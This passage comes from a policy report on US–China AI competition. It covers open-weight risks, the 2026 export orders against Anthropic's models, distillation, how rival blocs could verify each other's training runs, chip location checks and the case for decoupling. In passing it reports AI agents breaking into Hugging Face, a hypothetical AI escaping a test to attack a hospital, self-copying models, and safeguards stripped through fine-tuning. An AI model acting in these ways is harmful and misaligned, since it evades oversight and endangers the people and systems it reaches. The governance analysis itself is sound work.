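Gomes replies that closed models have the same weakness. Researchers removed the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's own service for customising it. But OpenAI could close the service or suspend the customer. Nobody can cut off access to weights stored on someone else's computer, which is why the British institute calls the risk of misuse from open weights persistent and irreversible.

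Delaying a model's release also has some value. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before attackers had a comparable model. Zhipu's two-week delay gave defenders far less time. The House committees describe harm that has already occurred. They report that in late September and early October, an attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model to break into several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions.

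Defenders benefit from open weights too. They can search their code for flaws without sending it to a provider, and no government can switch their model off. Restriction therefore makes most sense for the few models whose new abilities defenders have not yet had time to prepare for. Restricting older models would have significant drawbacks and achieve little, because copies are already widely available.

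Gomes prefers to build controls into the chips, so that the hardware can prove what a model's users are running or block unapproved work. Existing chips would lack these features for years. The plan also depends on Nvidia and TSMC, so it would do little about models running on Huawei's chips unless Beijing required something similar.

### The American model controls of June 2026

Washington's order to Anthropic in June 2026 restricted closed models, which a government can withdraw. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) sets out the legal steps, drawing mainly on a note by the law firm Mayer Brown. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells a company that particular exports need a licence. The letter covered any transfer of the Mythos and Fable models to a foreign person, even one working legally in the United States. Anthropic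 withdrew both models for all users because it couldn't sort them by nationality at short notice.

A second letter, on 26 June, exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos. Foreign access to Fable, the more widely used model, resumed on 1 July with tighter safeguards. Reports suggest the government acted after someone found a way around the models' safeguards.

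The Commerce Department used powers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and its regulations. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration never enforced, had covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The June letter went further in one respect by controlling the use of a model that stayed on American servers. The government had not generally treated such remote use as an export.

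For a country with no frontier developer, this meant that businesses and government users lost a tool for 19 days without notice, usually with no claim to compensation. At first, even allies were not exempt. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this to satellite navigation, where Europe built Galileo partly because the United States could deny it GPS despite decades of alliance.

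Building a substitute for a frontier model is harder. The cost of training one multiplies by two to three and a half each year, and the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run such models. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise smaller states to negotiate guarantees of access, pool resources with their neighbours, and run open-weight models on their own servers. Some would struggle even with that, as only 30 countries had public cloud regions with GPUs in a count that Gomes cites.

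An open-weight model protects a state from a sudden cut-off, because nobody can withdraw a copy the state already has, but it does not guarantee access to later versions. Beijing could stop further releases, for instance after someone used a Chinese model against Chinese interests, and a state relying on Chinese models would then fall further behind each month.

### Stopping rivals from learning from American models

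American companies also want to stop Chinese labs from distilling their models. On 8 September the FBI, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from advanced American models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). The House committees say that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts and proxy networks to do it. They recommend that companies share information about such attempts and that the government penalize those responsible.

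It is hard to stop rivals from learning from a model's outputs because each question may look like an ordinary customer's. Hiding the model's reasoning helps, since a rival can learn more from the steps than from the final answer. But in *GLM-5.3*, Interconnects cites a recent paper in which simple methods recovered hidden reasoning, and asks why American labs have been so slow to fix this.

Interconnects also doubts that distillation is the major factor in Chinese progress. ChinaTalk thinks Chinese labs gain about seven months by following American ones, but that includes other kinds of copying, so blocking distillation alone would set them back by less than seven months.

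The defences have mixed effects on supervision. An American provider learns more about who is using its models when it checks customers more strictly. But hiding the models' reasoning leaves those customers with less information about the models, and Irregular advises anyone who deploys an AI agent to monitor the agent's reasoning.

### Whether restrictions send users to Chinese models

Chinese open-weight models were popular well before June 2026, mainly because they are cheap. *Red Lines* found that comparable American models cost up to 17 times as much. The House committees obtained documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, and say American companies adopt the Chinese models for their cost, customisation and near-frontier performance. The committees add that the United States has no open-weight alternative at the price and performance the market wants.

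The June controls gave foreign customers a different reason to switch. A July commentary from the Peterson Institute, an American economics research group, argued that ad hoc controls on American models could help China. This is plausible, particularly for governments and banks that can't risk losing a model overnight. It is hard to confirm from download figures because they would probably have risen anyway as the models improved. The controls lasted less than three weeks, so the fear of another order probably matters more than the outage.

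Limits on distillation could have the opposite effect. They take nothing away from ordinary foreign customers, and if they slow Chinese labs, the free Chinese models become less attractive. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) lists them among the pressures that could widen the Chinese lag. But if American companies enforced the limits by refusing customers in whole countries, they would give those customers the same reason to download a Chinese model as the June order did.

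## Whether rival blocs can verify each other's AI development

Outsiders can test released models and track some chip sales, but neither method shows what a rival's developers are training now. Governments could fill this gap by agreeing to let each other check what their developers claim to be doing.

Verification of this kind starts with a declaration. Suppose Washington and Beijing agree that developers must test any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP for dangerous abilities before releasing it widely. A Chinese lab then declares a 90-day training run on 100,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips. If each chip supplies half as much compute as an H100 and utilisation is 40%, the run uses about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, so the rule applies. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* breaks the job of checking such a declaration into four questions:

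- Did the lab train the model in the way it declared?
- Does the model meet the rule, in this case by passing the test?
- Did the declared chips do any other large job?
- Does anyone have a large cluster that they haven't declared?

A developer that wants to cheat will do so where inspectors are least likely to notice, so a verification scheme is bad if it handles even one of these four questions badly.

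American officials can work on the last question without Beijing's help, using satellites, trade records and spies. They can also test the model themselves if the lab publishes its weights. The first and third questions are about what happens inside a data centre, and apart from espionage, the main ways to answer them require the host's consent. For example, American officials can't put a power meter in a Chinese data centre without Beijing's permission.

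### Checking a declared training run

The most direct evidence would come from the chips. A feature called secure boot lets a chip start only with approved software. That software could log which code and data the chip processed, and sign the record with a secret key stored in the chip so that inspectors could tell if anyone had altered the log. A related feature, Confidential Computing, could let inspectors test a lab's model without seeing its parameters and without the lab seeing their questions. Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted confidential safety tests of this kind with Anthropic.

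This kind of verification does not require an American chip. Huawei is among the companies that have built or announced a form of Confidential Computing. But American inspectors would rely on logs signed by a chip that Huawei designed and a Chinese factory made, and either Huawei or the manufacturer could have left a way to sign false logs. The Chinese government would have the same worry about Nvidia's chips in American data centres.

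On-chip reports are the most informative method but also the hardest for a rival to trust. Such features have a poor security record even when no hostile government is involved. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. To reassure a rival, a chip designer would have to disclose much of its design and let the other side cut open sample chips to compare them with the design.

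Inspectors could instead attach their own devices. A network tap copies a random sample of the data passing between servers, and inspectors check whether it fits the declared run. A power sensor provides less direct evidence. A run of known size on known chips should take a predictable amount of time and power, so if it takes suspiciously long or draws too much power, the lab may also be using the chips for something else.

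Neither device depends on who designed the chips, although inspectors would have to learn how Huawei's Ascend chips behave under different workloads before they could interpret their power use. Taps are useful only if the lab leaves the data unencrypted or shares the key. The most thorough taps would also require changes to the hardware that connects the chips, so Huawei or Nvidia would have to cooperate.

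Both sides could more easily trust a monitoring sensor than a whole AI chip, because the sensor can be simple. They could agree on one open design and use it in both countries. The host country could take apart a random sample to look for hidden transmitters, and keep the rest off the internet. The inspectors could seal the sensors in cases that would reveal tampering. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* still treats espionage and sabotage through such devices as a serious risk. Precise measurements might also require one sensor per chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them.

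Measuring from outside is also imprecise. If the sensors in the Ascend data centre could miss 10% of the work done there (an invented figure), the lab could hide the equivalent of 5,000 H100s, enough for 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. That is well below the limit in the imagined agreement but above the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Sensors would therefore suit a rule about the very largest runs better than one with a low limit.

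A third method is to repeat part of the training. The lab saves copies of the parameters at intervals during training, along with a record of the data used in between. Inspectors pick some intervals at random, repeat the training from the copy saved at the start of each, and check whether the result roughly matches the next copy. Repeating 1% of the Ascend run would take about 500 H100s for 90 days. The lab might still forge a record that passes, so inspectors would also need tests for forgeries, which researchers have not finished developing.

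The two sides would also have to agree on where to repeat the work. One proposal is a small "trusted cluster", a building in which the inspectors supply and guard the chips while the host controls everything that leaves. If the inspectors used Ascends, they would again be relying on Huawei. If they used Nvidia chips, the lab would have to convert its code, and the results would match only approximately. American inspectors would also need an American export licence to bring H100s into China. Putting the cluster in a third country would mean sending the model's parameters abroad, which the export rules Beijing proposed in October might restrict.

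### Finding what nobody declared

These methods work only on clusters that inspectors know exist. To rule out hidden ones, inspectors would have to track chips from the factory to declared data centres, which they could do by checking random samples. If 2% of the chips on the factory's list are missing, 150 random checks will find at least one missing chip about 95% of the time, because the chance that all 150 are present is 0.98^150, or about 5%. Sampling works equally well for Ascends and H100s, and the only equipment it needs is hard-to-fake serial numbers and perhaps some cameras. But it can't reveal chips that the factory left off the list, so inspectors would need access to the factory too.

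AI developers' staff are another source of evidence. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 credits 287 contributors and Google's paper on Gemini credits 1,254, so a secret frontier project would probably need many people to keep quiet. Governments could give staff regular private meetings with inspectors, or interview them and compare their answers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests offering whistleblowers rewards, as the American financial regulator does, and asylum for their families.

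Whistleblowing and interviews avoid the problem of untrusted hardware, and governments could start using them quickly, but their reliability is much harder to judge. A state could staff a secret project with a few people it watches closely, and it will need fewer people as AI systems take over more of the research.

Inspectors also need a way to follow up a tip. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. No member has ever used this power. An AI treaty could copy the clause, but a government that suspected a secret computing cluster would still have to decide whether to accuse a rival publicly on evidence it might prefer not to reveal.

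Some research would probably escape verification. Scher cites a finding that developers could have made about half of the algorithmic advances in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less compute than eight H100s provide, and knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. An agreement between the blocs could therefore cover large training runs much more easily than research that reduces the compute later runs need.

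### Location checks and the H20 affair

The monitoring feature closest to wide use establishes only a chip's approximate location, and one government can require it without an agreement. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the usual method, in which a server at a known place sends a signal to the chip, the chip replies with proof of its identity, and the server measures the delay.

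No signal travels faster than light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so

greatest possible distance in kilometres = 150 × delay in milliseconds

A chip that responds to a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds is at most 750 kilometres away. It can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is far away, since the network may be congested.

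*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that several dozen servers, costing less than $1 million over several years, would be enough to check where chips are located. A location check could expose a smuggled chip, but it doesn't show what the chip is computing or who is renting it.

In May 2025 American lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act, which would make location checks on exported chips compulsory. The text quoted in TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs* gives the Commerce Department 180 days to require these checks on the chips the bill covers before they go to any foreign country. MeriTalk's *Sen. Cotton Introduces Bill to Safeguard Advanced AI Chips* adds that exporters would have to report diversion and tampering, and that the government would study other security mechanisms it might later require.

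Beijing reacted before the bill had advanced. On 31 July 2025, soon after Washington agreed to let Nvidia sell its H20 chip to China again, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain the chip's "backdoor security risks". The regulator gave two reasons in a statement quoted in TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025). American lawmakers had called for tracking features on exported chips, and American AI experts had supposedly revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies were mature.

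dientuungdung.vn's *Nvidia phản bác cáo buộc bảo mật từ Trung Quốc* reports that Nvidia denied putting backdoors in its chips, and that a social media account linked to Chinese state television nevertheless advised people not to buy the H20. Neither statement was evidence that the H20 had a backdoor.

The H20 affair is a poor test of whether monitoring hardware drives buyers away. Nobody showed that the H20 contained any such hardware, and the objection came from a regulator rather than from customers. In the same week, Nvidia reportedly ordered 300,000 more H20s from TSMC to meet Chinese demand, according to dientuungdung.vn's *Chip AI H20 của Nvidia bị giám sát gắt gao*.

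Beijing also wanted to protect Chinese chipmakers, as its later refusal of most H200s showed. By May 2026 it had also blocked the H20 and banned one of Nvidia's gaming chips, according to Antena 3's *Beijingul a interzis un cip Nvidia*. It would probably have rejected these chips without the bill, but the bill gave it a security argument for doing so that other governments may find persuasive.

The Chip Security Act is now close to becoming law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in 2026, and by November the Senate had put it in its version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval the Act needed agreed to keep it in the final package. Congress still has to pass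 the defence bill, as it has every year for half a century.

If it does, customers in places such as Malaysia and the Emirates will provide a better test. A buyer there who doesn't mean to smuggle chips loses little from a location check, and Huawei has few chips to offer as an alternative. A remote shut-off function would be much harder to accept, and Ansari expects many states to refuse it. The bill as introduced doesn't require one, but the study of further mechanisms gives buyers some reason to wonder what will follow. The bill would also make the Chinese regulator partly right, since any covered chip that Washington licensed for sale to China would have to include the location check.

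### What the START inspections show

The United States and the Soviet Union had separate weapons industries and very little trust in each other, but they accepted intrusive checks in the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991. Each side told the other how many missiles, launchers and bombers it had and where they were, and let inspectors visit to confirm it. American inspectors kept a permanent post outside a missile factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, where they could check any departing vehicle large enough to carry a missile.

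New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. The inspections stopped in 2020 and never resumed, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

START shows that rivals can verify each other's weapons without sharing a supply chain. Inspectors at a chip factory would have to monitor Ascend chips as the inspectors posted at Votkinsk monitored missiles. Scher points out that treaties from SALT I, in 1972, to New START also forbade each side from interfering with the other's satellites and similar means of monitoring. The blocs could easily do the same for AI by promising not to disguise data centres or hide their cooling equipment.

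The comparison with START is weaker in other respects. The treaty limited how many weapons each side had, so inspectors could do most of their work by counting and never needed to learn how a warhead worked. Counting chips doesn't show whether a data centre is serving chatbots or training a dangerous model. To find out, inspectors have to get close to a company's code, data and parameters, which are its most valuable secrets.

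Chips are also much easier to move than missiles, and Ansari notes that they aren't radioactive, so border detectors can't find them. Once someone has copied a model's parameters, destroying the original achieves nothing. Better algorithms can make a limit on compute too loose within one or two years, whereas a limit on warheads still means the same thing after ten.

China was never a party to START, and it has been wary of much smaller steps. In ChinaTalk's *Seeing Xi + APEC Readout Deep Read*, the former American defence official Michèle Flournoy recalls offering Chinese officers hotlines and other Cold War measures. They replied that such protection would encourage the United States to take more risks. They also treated the measures as a favour to Washington and wanted something in return. Beijing has since agreed, in September 2026, to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between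 the two militaries, but a hotline is a much smaller step than admitting inspectors.

### How ready the methods are

In April 2026, Ansari rated 20 verification mechanisms on a four-point scale, from deployable now to speculative. The ratings are one researcher's reading of published work, so secret programmes may be further ahead.

| Method | Rating | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Deployable now | Enough inspectors for continuous coverage |
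| Power monitoring | Deployable now to find large sites, near-term to recognise AI work | Published rates of false alarms |
| Register of chips | Near-term | Reliable identification of each chip |
| Location checks by signal delay | Near-term | Strong protection against tampering |
| On-chip reports | Needs research | Support for thousands of chips at once, resistance to physical attack |
| Re-running training | Needs research | Proof that a lab can't forge the record |
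| Joint approval before a run starts | Speculative | Any working prototype |

Some methods also perform better in cooperative tests than they would against a rival. Software that classifies what a cloud computer is doing has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it on users trying to fool it.

Ansari concludes that the methods a treaty needs most are the least mature, and that time to develop them is limited. New chip features would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread. If work had begun in April 2026, they would be in wide use between late 2031 and 2034. Ansari expects chip manufacturing to stay concentrated enough for governments to insist on such features until sometime between 2032 and 2036.

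That deadline applies mainly to chips from the shared supply chain. Washington cannot make Huawei add a reporting feature even now, while production is concentrated, but Beijing could order one at any time if it wanted an agreement. Decoupling therefore makes Chinese consent more important than the pace of engineering. The deadline also matters less for sensors and taps, because governments could fit some versions to chips already in data centres.

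*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) judged that each technical method it considered could eventually work, but that a determined state could get around them for now. Spending on the problem has been small. The paper counts $4.1 million in 2024 grants for research on secure devices attached to chips, enough to buy about 140 H100s at the price it gives.

For the Ascend run in the example, the two governments could use inspections, staff interviews and rough power readings fairly soon. These would make it risky to hide a very large run at a declared site, but they would not prove that the lab had trained the model exactly as it said.

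### What governments have agreed

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI risks, but not to inspect each other. Both signed the Bletchley Declaration at a British summit in November 2023, along with 26 other countries and the EU. BusinessLIVE's *US, China and scores of governments sign AI safety ‘Bletchley Declaration’* (2023) reports that the declaration encouraged developers to be open about how they measure and limit dangerous capabilities. The declaration did not assign anyone to check whether developers did so.

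Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The Washington meeting produced the main result on AI. According to a White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two countries set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for communicating about incidents. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI.

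Before the Shenzhen meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides also expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That exchange could help each side interpret the other's test results. But President Trump had already ruled out going much further. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes his view that a country in the lead doesn't "open it up", and he put the American lead at a year or more. Most methods for checking a declared training run would require that kind of openness.

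The incident channel doesn't verify anything either, since each government decides what to report through it and may not know what there is to report. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says both countries would first need to require major AI companies to report serious incidents to their own governments, then agree on which ones to pass on, and probably appoint technical staff to do it. OpenAI took 84 days to tell Australia about the Medicare break-in, and a hotline between governments would not have shortened that delay.

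A communication channel between the two governments could still prevent a bad misunderstanding. If an AI system escaped from a test in one country and attacked a hospital in the other, the victim might take it for a deliberate attack. An early call would help, but the government receiving it would have to decide whether to believe the explanation, and it currently would have little means of checking.

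The two governments also disagree about where wider rules should come from. Beijing wants the United Nations to have a central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Two days before the Washington summit, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme to control AI", as The Korea Times' *Xi says US, China reach new trade arrangement during summit with Trump* (2026) reports.

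Both countries also belong to the G20, a group of the largest economies, which adopted non-binding AI principles in 2019. In *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race*, Turobov (2025) examined 71 of the group's official documents from 2016 to 2024 and found that those on AI governance never used the language of rivalry or an arms race. Turobov sees this as evidence that cooperation can survive tension elsewhere. The absence of such language may also just reflect how the documents are written, since governments that need everyone's agreement tend to leave out their disputes.

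Britain, which takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, wants the group to do more on AI. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" for leaders to agree at a summit on 27 and 28 November 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four aims: human control, openness about risks and incidents, checks by independent experts, and public benefit. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed technical standards before the G20 meets in Miami this month.

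American support for the plan is doubtful. The Associated Press article *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that President Trump said in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. It also reports that the American testing centre gets about $10 million a year, around an eighth of the British institute's budget.

The compact comes closest to verification in its promise of independent checks. Downing Street says experts would check that developers are managing their risks. It doesn't say whether those experts could come from another country or whether foreign governments would see their findings, and without one or the other a rival bloc would learn little from the checks.

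## The case for decoupling

The United States and China have no agreed way to check each other's AI development and may not have one for years. A government worried about what the other is building could try to delay it instead. Supporters of this policy say that denying a rival chips and chipmaking tools allows more time for safety work at home and keeps the number of chip factories small enough to govern later. They also give security reasons, only some of which concern supervision.

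### Buying time

Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives the best-known version of the argument about time. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote the essay in September after two worrying developments: AI was doing more of the work of building the next AI (recursive self-improvement), and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents that behaved as badly could take over the entire internet. Amodei argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities would greatly reduce the danger if developers spent it on alignment, the work of making models pursue the goals people intend.

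Amodei proposes slowing frontier AI development without stopping it, but competition with China limits how much. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports his view that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. He therefore wants the lead to be as large as possible, to provide "breathing room" (TechRadar, *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*). According to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026), this would require Washington to refuse to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access.

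A lead works like a fixed budget. Suppose the leader is eight months ahead and slows down while the follower carries on as before. Then

months until the lead is gone = lead ÷ (1 − new pace as a share of the old)

If the leader slows to half its old pace, its lead lasts 16 months, and if it slows to three-quarters, the lead lasts 32. Either way, the leader gives up eight months of progress in total.

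An extra year or two would be longer than the current American lead, which most estimates put at six to nine months in late 2026. CAISI put GLM-5.3 only four months behind on cyberattacks, one of Amodei's main worries. Bauschard objects that people talk about "the lead" without saying what it is a lead in. For a government deciding how long it can test a model, the relevant lead is in the dangerous ability it is testing for.

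Anthropic's May 2026 policy paper *2028* argues that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by closing off smuggled chips, offshore rentals and distillation. This is possible, but nearly everything would have to work. On the simple model of delay used earlier, strict enforcement that doubles the compute ratio adds about four to eight months, which would bring the lead to between 10 and 17 months. Stopping Chinese labs from learning from American ones might add up to seven more months, but some of that learning is copying ideas that American labs have shown to work, which no export rule can stop.

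Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei wants Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. If a company trained three such models a year (an invented figure), the waiting periods would total six to nine months. The actual delay would be shorter, because staff and older models could keep working during them. Even so, a rule like this could use up much of the present lead over China within a few years unless China also slowed down.

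The budget may be larger than the formula suggests, because the formula assumes that the follower's pace doesn't depend on the leader's. If Chinese labs advance partly by copying American models, they will slow down when there is less to copy. mtslive, in *America First*, suggests that coordination among American labs alone might then preserve their lead, but calls the idea speculative and calls for measuring how much of each foreign release derives from American models. If the share is high, the United States can be more cautious and has less need to deny China technology.

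### Whether denial works soon enough

The argument also assumes that a shortage of chips holds back the rival's best developer. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* points out that China doesn't need as many chips as the United States, only enough in one place for one lab to keep up. It projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China about 4.6 million. On those figures, China could match the largest American training clusters of the time, which had about 100,000 chips, and possibly clusters several times larger.

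CSIS expects this approach to fail later, when training a single frontier model may take millions of chips. If so, the controls would hold China back most towards 2030, whereas Amodei was worried about the following year. In the short term, the United States mostly has to rely on the lead it already has.

There are two replies to this. First, the controls have been in force since 2022, so they have probably contributed to the existing lead, and Anthropic notes that executives at leading Chinese labs blame the controls for their shortage of compute. Second, concentrating chips in one lab takes them from the other labs and leaves fewer to serve users. More than 80% of the Chinese chips in the CSIS count were either Huawei's or weaker chips that Nvidia designed for China, so the total overstates what one lab could do with its share.

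### Whether the time would go to caution

A lead in AI helps supervision only if those who hold it use it to be careful. Anthropic argues that in a close race, companies feel more pressure to skip safety measures, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. A comfortable lead should ease both the pressure and the fear.

American companies slowed down at times in 2026. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June, apart from an early release to selected partners, and Amodei later wrote that the company probably lost much of a several-month lead as a result. *The AI safety debate*, in the Indian Express, reports that OpenAI temporarily slowed its scaling after its own security incidents and paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run. In November, Anthropic said it had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. It also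 now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on more capable ones.

Fear seems to explain these decisions better than a comfortable lead. Observer's *Dario Amodei Challenges Jensen Huang’s Vision of Global A.I. Integration* (2026) reports that in January Amodei said the United States couldn't slow down because adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace. By September he wanted to slow down, and neither of the two reasons in the essay was that the lead had grown. OpenAI paused after an accident.

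Other evidence suggests that companies use their lead to release more products. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay and two more models in November, shortly before its shares began trading. Outsiders can't check the six-week delay, because only Anthropic knew the original date. The article accepts that Anthropic did postpone something, since it disclosed the delay to investors in its October prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, repeats a critic's list that includes $500 billion in computing deals and the company's decision to drop its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it can't show that the risks are acceptable.

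Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. In *AI #196*, thezvi reports that OpenAI released two new models, published data on how well its models predict text, and proposed using such figures to track the pace of progress.

American AI companies compete mainly with each other. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, blames the danger on a handful of American companies racing for customers and investors. Amodei partly agrees, and called six weeks a very substantial delay because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Suppose the United States is nine months ahead of China, but a company is two months ahead of its nearest American competitor. The company can delay only two months before that competitor catches up, and denying chips to China doesn't give it any longer.

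Only an agreement among the companies or a law that covers all of them would let them use the national lead to slow down. Amodei proposes both, but says some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support. The government hasn't shown much interest. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". The September accord was voluntary, and Congress has not passed a law limiting the pace of AI development.

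The June order against Anthropic's models is a partial exception. ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* points out that the order came from an administration that had mocked its predecessor for overregulating AI. *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the government then restricted OpenAI's models too. Washington was therefore willing to give up some commercial advantage when a particular flaw alarmed it. But the order was an export control and did not require slower or safer development.

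Supporters can reply that denial makes a national speed limit feasible, even if it doesn't produce one. According to Rhodium Group, hawks argue that if self-improving AI is dangerous enough to need speed limits, the United States can accept them only if China slows down too. That is a reasonable argument for a large slowdown, but it applies less to a modest one. According to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei says the United States already has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. So in 2026, a binding rule for American companies would probably have done more for caution than a few extra months of lead.

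### Keeping chip production concentrated

Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, gives a reason for limiting the spread of chipmaking that doesn't depend on who is ahead. Governments may one day decide that AI is too dangerous to develop further, and Barnett asks whether they could still halt development. Barnett envisages a regime that would ban training runs above a compute limit, move large clusters of chips into monitored data centres, track new chips and restrict research that would make the limit useless. People could still use existing models.

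Barnett finds 15 ways in which governments could lose this option and judges how hard each would be to reverse.

| Reversibility | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed; a new approach to AI makes compute limits ineffective; someone develops a catastrophically dangerous model; someone releases one; someone releases a model that can survive and copy itself without human help |
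| Difficult | Governments lose track of existing chips; they lose track of new production; training spreads across small sites; research restrictions fail; society comes to depend on AI; geopolitics changes, for example through a war or the spread of AI development to more countries |
| Reversible | Developers defeat the monitoring of chips; AI companies gain political influence; states refuse verification; threats of enforcement aren't credible |

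Developing a dangerous model is almost impossible to reverse because nobody can prove that every copy is gone. Training creates many copies across many chips, and the parameters of the largest open-weight models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Barnett's definition of a catastrophically dangerous model also includes one that couldn't cause a catastrophe itself but could do enough AI research to build a dangerous successor.

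Losing track of chip production is one step less serious than the irreversible outcomes, but it can lead to them. A state could use uncounted chips to train a dangerous model, and with better algorithms it would need fewer of them. Barnett therefore recommends export controls on chipmaking equipment, to keep chip factories in few countries. At a minimum, governments should allow exports of this equipment only to places likely to comply with a later verification regime.

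One objection is that nobody has agreed to such a regime, so governments would accept the drawbacks of decoupling now for an option they may never use. Barnett replies that the drawbacks are small and that there may be no clear warning before it is too late. The second point is stronger, because the drawbacks depend on how China responds, and nobody can be sure in advance that they will be small.

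Concentrating chip production also doesn't address the risk that an American company trains a dangerous model on chips everyone can count. Barnett lists the race to automate AI research among the trends that could make restraint impossible, and American companies lead that race. Amodei wants them to stay ahead and be careful, while Barnett's regime would require everyone, including the leader, to stop before reaching a certain point. A lead could make that point arrive sooner if the leader uses it to build the first model that can automate research.

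### Why equipment differs from finished chips

Barnett's argument supports controls on equipment more clearly than controls on chips. The roughly 880,000 H200-class chips that Washington approved for China would supply at least as much compute as Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026. China gets no more of these chips if the United States stops selling them, but a factory with its own tools can produce the same amount every year. At that rate, Huawei would add 4.4 million H100-equivalents in five years, and foreign governments would get no sales records.

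A chip ban also has mixed effects on counting chips. It keeps some chips out of a country that might refuse inspections, and Barnett considers such refusal a serious obstacle to restraint. But it also creates demand for smuggled and Chinese chips, which are harder to account for than an H200 sold under licence to a known buyer.

The arguments about time and concentration conflict over rented chips. Barnett would limit small buyers' direct purchases and offer them cloud access instead, because this keeps chips in a few large data centres that governments can track. On this view, a Chinese developer renting chips in a monitored American data centre is fairly easy to restrain later. But someone who wants to lengthen the American lead would end the rental.

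Equipment controls also have a weakness, which is that they encourage China to build its own tools, and a complete Chinese supply chain is the kind of spread that Barnett wants to prevent. But China was already trying to build one, and its progress has been slow even though the first equipment controls date from 2019 (CNAS 2025), three years before the chip controls. So far the equipment bans seem to have slowed Chinese chipmaking more than the chip bans have helped it.

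The controls may also make Beijing less willing to accept inspections. Barnett classifies a refusal to accept verification as reversible and the spread of chipmaking as difficult to reverse. If that is right, it makes sense to risk a refusal to prevent the spread. The tradeoff is much worse if the dispute grows into a lasting conflict, which Barnett also considers difficult to reverse.

### Which security benefits help supervision

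Supporters of decoupling often combine supervision with national security, but a policy can serve one without helping the other.

Preventing model theft helps supervision, since no regulator can recall a stolen copy. But a chip ban doesn't keep hackers out of American servers, and it may make stealing a model more attractive to a lab that can't train its own. Better security at the developer addresses theft more directly, and Anthropic gave this as one reason for its six-week delay.

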